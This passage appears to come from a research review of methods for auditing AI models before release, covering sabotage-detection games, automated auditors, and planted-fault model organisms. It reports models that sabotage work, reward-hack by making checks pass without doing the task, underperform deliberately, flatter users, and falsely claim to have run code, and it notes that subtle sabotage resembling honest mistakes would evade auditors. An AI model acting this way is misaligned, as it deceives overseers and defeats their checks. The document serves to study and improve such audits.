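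For the sabotage game in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a light version of Anthropic's release audit. The auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts but exposed only one of the three saboteurs on its own. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage by the other two, but this evidence was lost when the agent averaged the scores and wrote an overall summary. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. A company that reads only the summary of an automated audit could therefore miss a fault that the audit recorded.

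Neither game gives a usable false-alarm rate. Auditors flagged all three sound models in one game, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 37%, and neither of the two in the other, which is compatible with a rate as high as 78%. The games also differed greatly in difficulty, since one team had built its models to defeat the auditors, while the saboteurs in the other game made no effort to hide. Treutlein and colleagues expect that models would be much harder to catch if their poor work was subtle and resembled honest mistakes.

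### What an auditor reads before it starts

A company could give an automated auditor its records of past failures before the auditor tests the next model. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in October 2026. They used Petri and let the auditor model invent scenarios for coding agents with no planted faults.

The study covered three behaviours: carrying out harmful instructions hidden among ordinary tasks, reward hacking (here, making a project's checks pass without doing the work), and sycophancy (endorsing a bad code change under pressure from the user). GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 each audited two targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The auditor worked with either no extra material, a real codebase to draw on, or transcripts of the target taking a published benchmark on a similar behaviour, plus the abstract of the benchmark's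 paper. Each combination ran 20 times, and three judge models scored the results from 1 to 10.

Only reward hacking changed consistently.

| Auditor and target | Nothing extra | Codebase | Transcripts and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5, Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

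The last column is weaker evidence for showing an auditor old transcripts than it appears, because most of the increase remained when Slater and colleagues supplied only the abstract. The auditor seems to have learned mainly from that short account of how models cheat, and much less from examples of this model cheating. With differently worded instructions for the same behaviour, the transcripts made no difference to the scores given by the researchers' own judges.

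The codebase lowered the scores of both targets that Grok audited, and a library of codebases did the same for three of the four pairs under the other instructions. The codebases may have restricted the auditor's imagination, in which case the lower scores understate the danger. Alternatively, the targets may have behaved better because the task looked more real, in which case the lower scores are closer to the truth. The scores cannot show which explanation is right without a planted fault to compare them against.

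These results are discouraging for a company with deployment records, but the evidence is indirect because the transcripts came from benchmarks. Real conversations are more varied, and Slater and colleagues suggest trying them. OpenAI's replays of real conversations, by contrast, predicted changes in behaviour somewhat better than its usual difficult prompts did. On present evidence, records are more useful as test inputs than as background reading for an auditor. A clear one-page description of a past failure may help an auditor almost as much as the logs.

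The table also shows how much a result can depend on the auditor. With nothing extra, GPT-5.6 Sol would have reported that Grok 4.5 almost never cheats, while Grok 4.5, auditing itself, would have reported a moderate problem. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditor models before relying on one.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

The main objection to all these experiments is that a fault someone has trained into a model on purpose may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident, and there are good reasons to expect either.

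Planted faults may be easier to detect than natural ones because narrow training changes a small part of a model and can leave visible traces, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge about AuditBench. They may also be harder to detect because researchers often train the model to hide them, whereas the flattery in GPT-4o was obvious to users within days. Taylor and colleagues note that a model trained directly to underperform need not reason about it in writing, which removes a clue that a naturally deceptive model might leave. But they also warn that their training method may have made the hidden abilities easier to restore.

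Planting a fault can also damage the rest of the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 small models that other researchers had released for such experiments. The models' general chat quality had fallen to about 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the original's. In a separate set of 19 models, one tool for reading internal activity worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge. Damage may therefore make a tool look worse than it would on an undamaged model. Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend training such models more gently and checking their general ability before using them to judge a tool.

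Even careful researchers can introduce faults they did not intend. AuditBench scanned its transcripts and found that some models continued past the end of their answers and wrote the user's next message. An error in the training data caused this in about a fifth of the transcripts. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. An auditor who had reported this real fault in the original models would have received no credit.

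In response to the objection, Sheshadri and colleagues advise testing tools on many kinds of training, since nobody knows which best imitates future faults, and distrusting any tool that works on only one. Anthropic notes in its work on auditing agents that planted behaviours may be unrepresentative but provide a known answer to score against.

Researchers can also test a method on natural faults that someone has already found by other means. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, briefly train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while letting only a small share of its adjustable parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up faster. This worked on planted faults, including those in seven AuditBench models, and on a natural fault in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes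 claims to have run code when it has not. With 5% of the parameters free to change, Qwen reached 64% of the level of false claims about code that full training produced. For two behaviours that an extensive search had not found in it, the figure was 0%. The auditor does not need to know what triggers the behaviour, but must already suspect it and have permission to train the model. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

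The experiments so far plant faults only in models, so they measure only static audits. A company could also test policy review by adding a bad rule to a draft rulebook and seeing whether reviewers object, or test production monitoring by sending invented conversations through it and counting the alerts. Common Sense Media did something similar when its testers posed as teenagers in danger on ChatGPT. Such tests should use invented accounts, because a fault planted in a product that real people use could harm them before anyone finds it.
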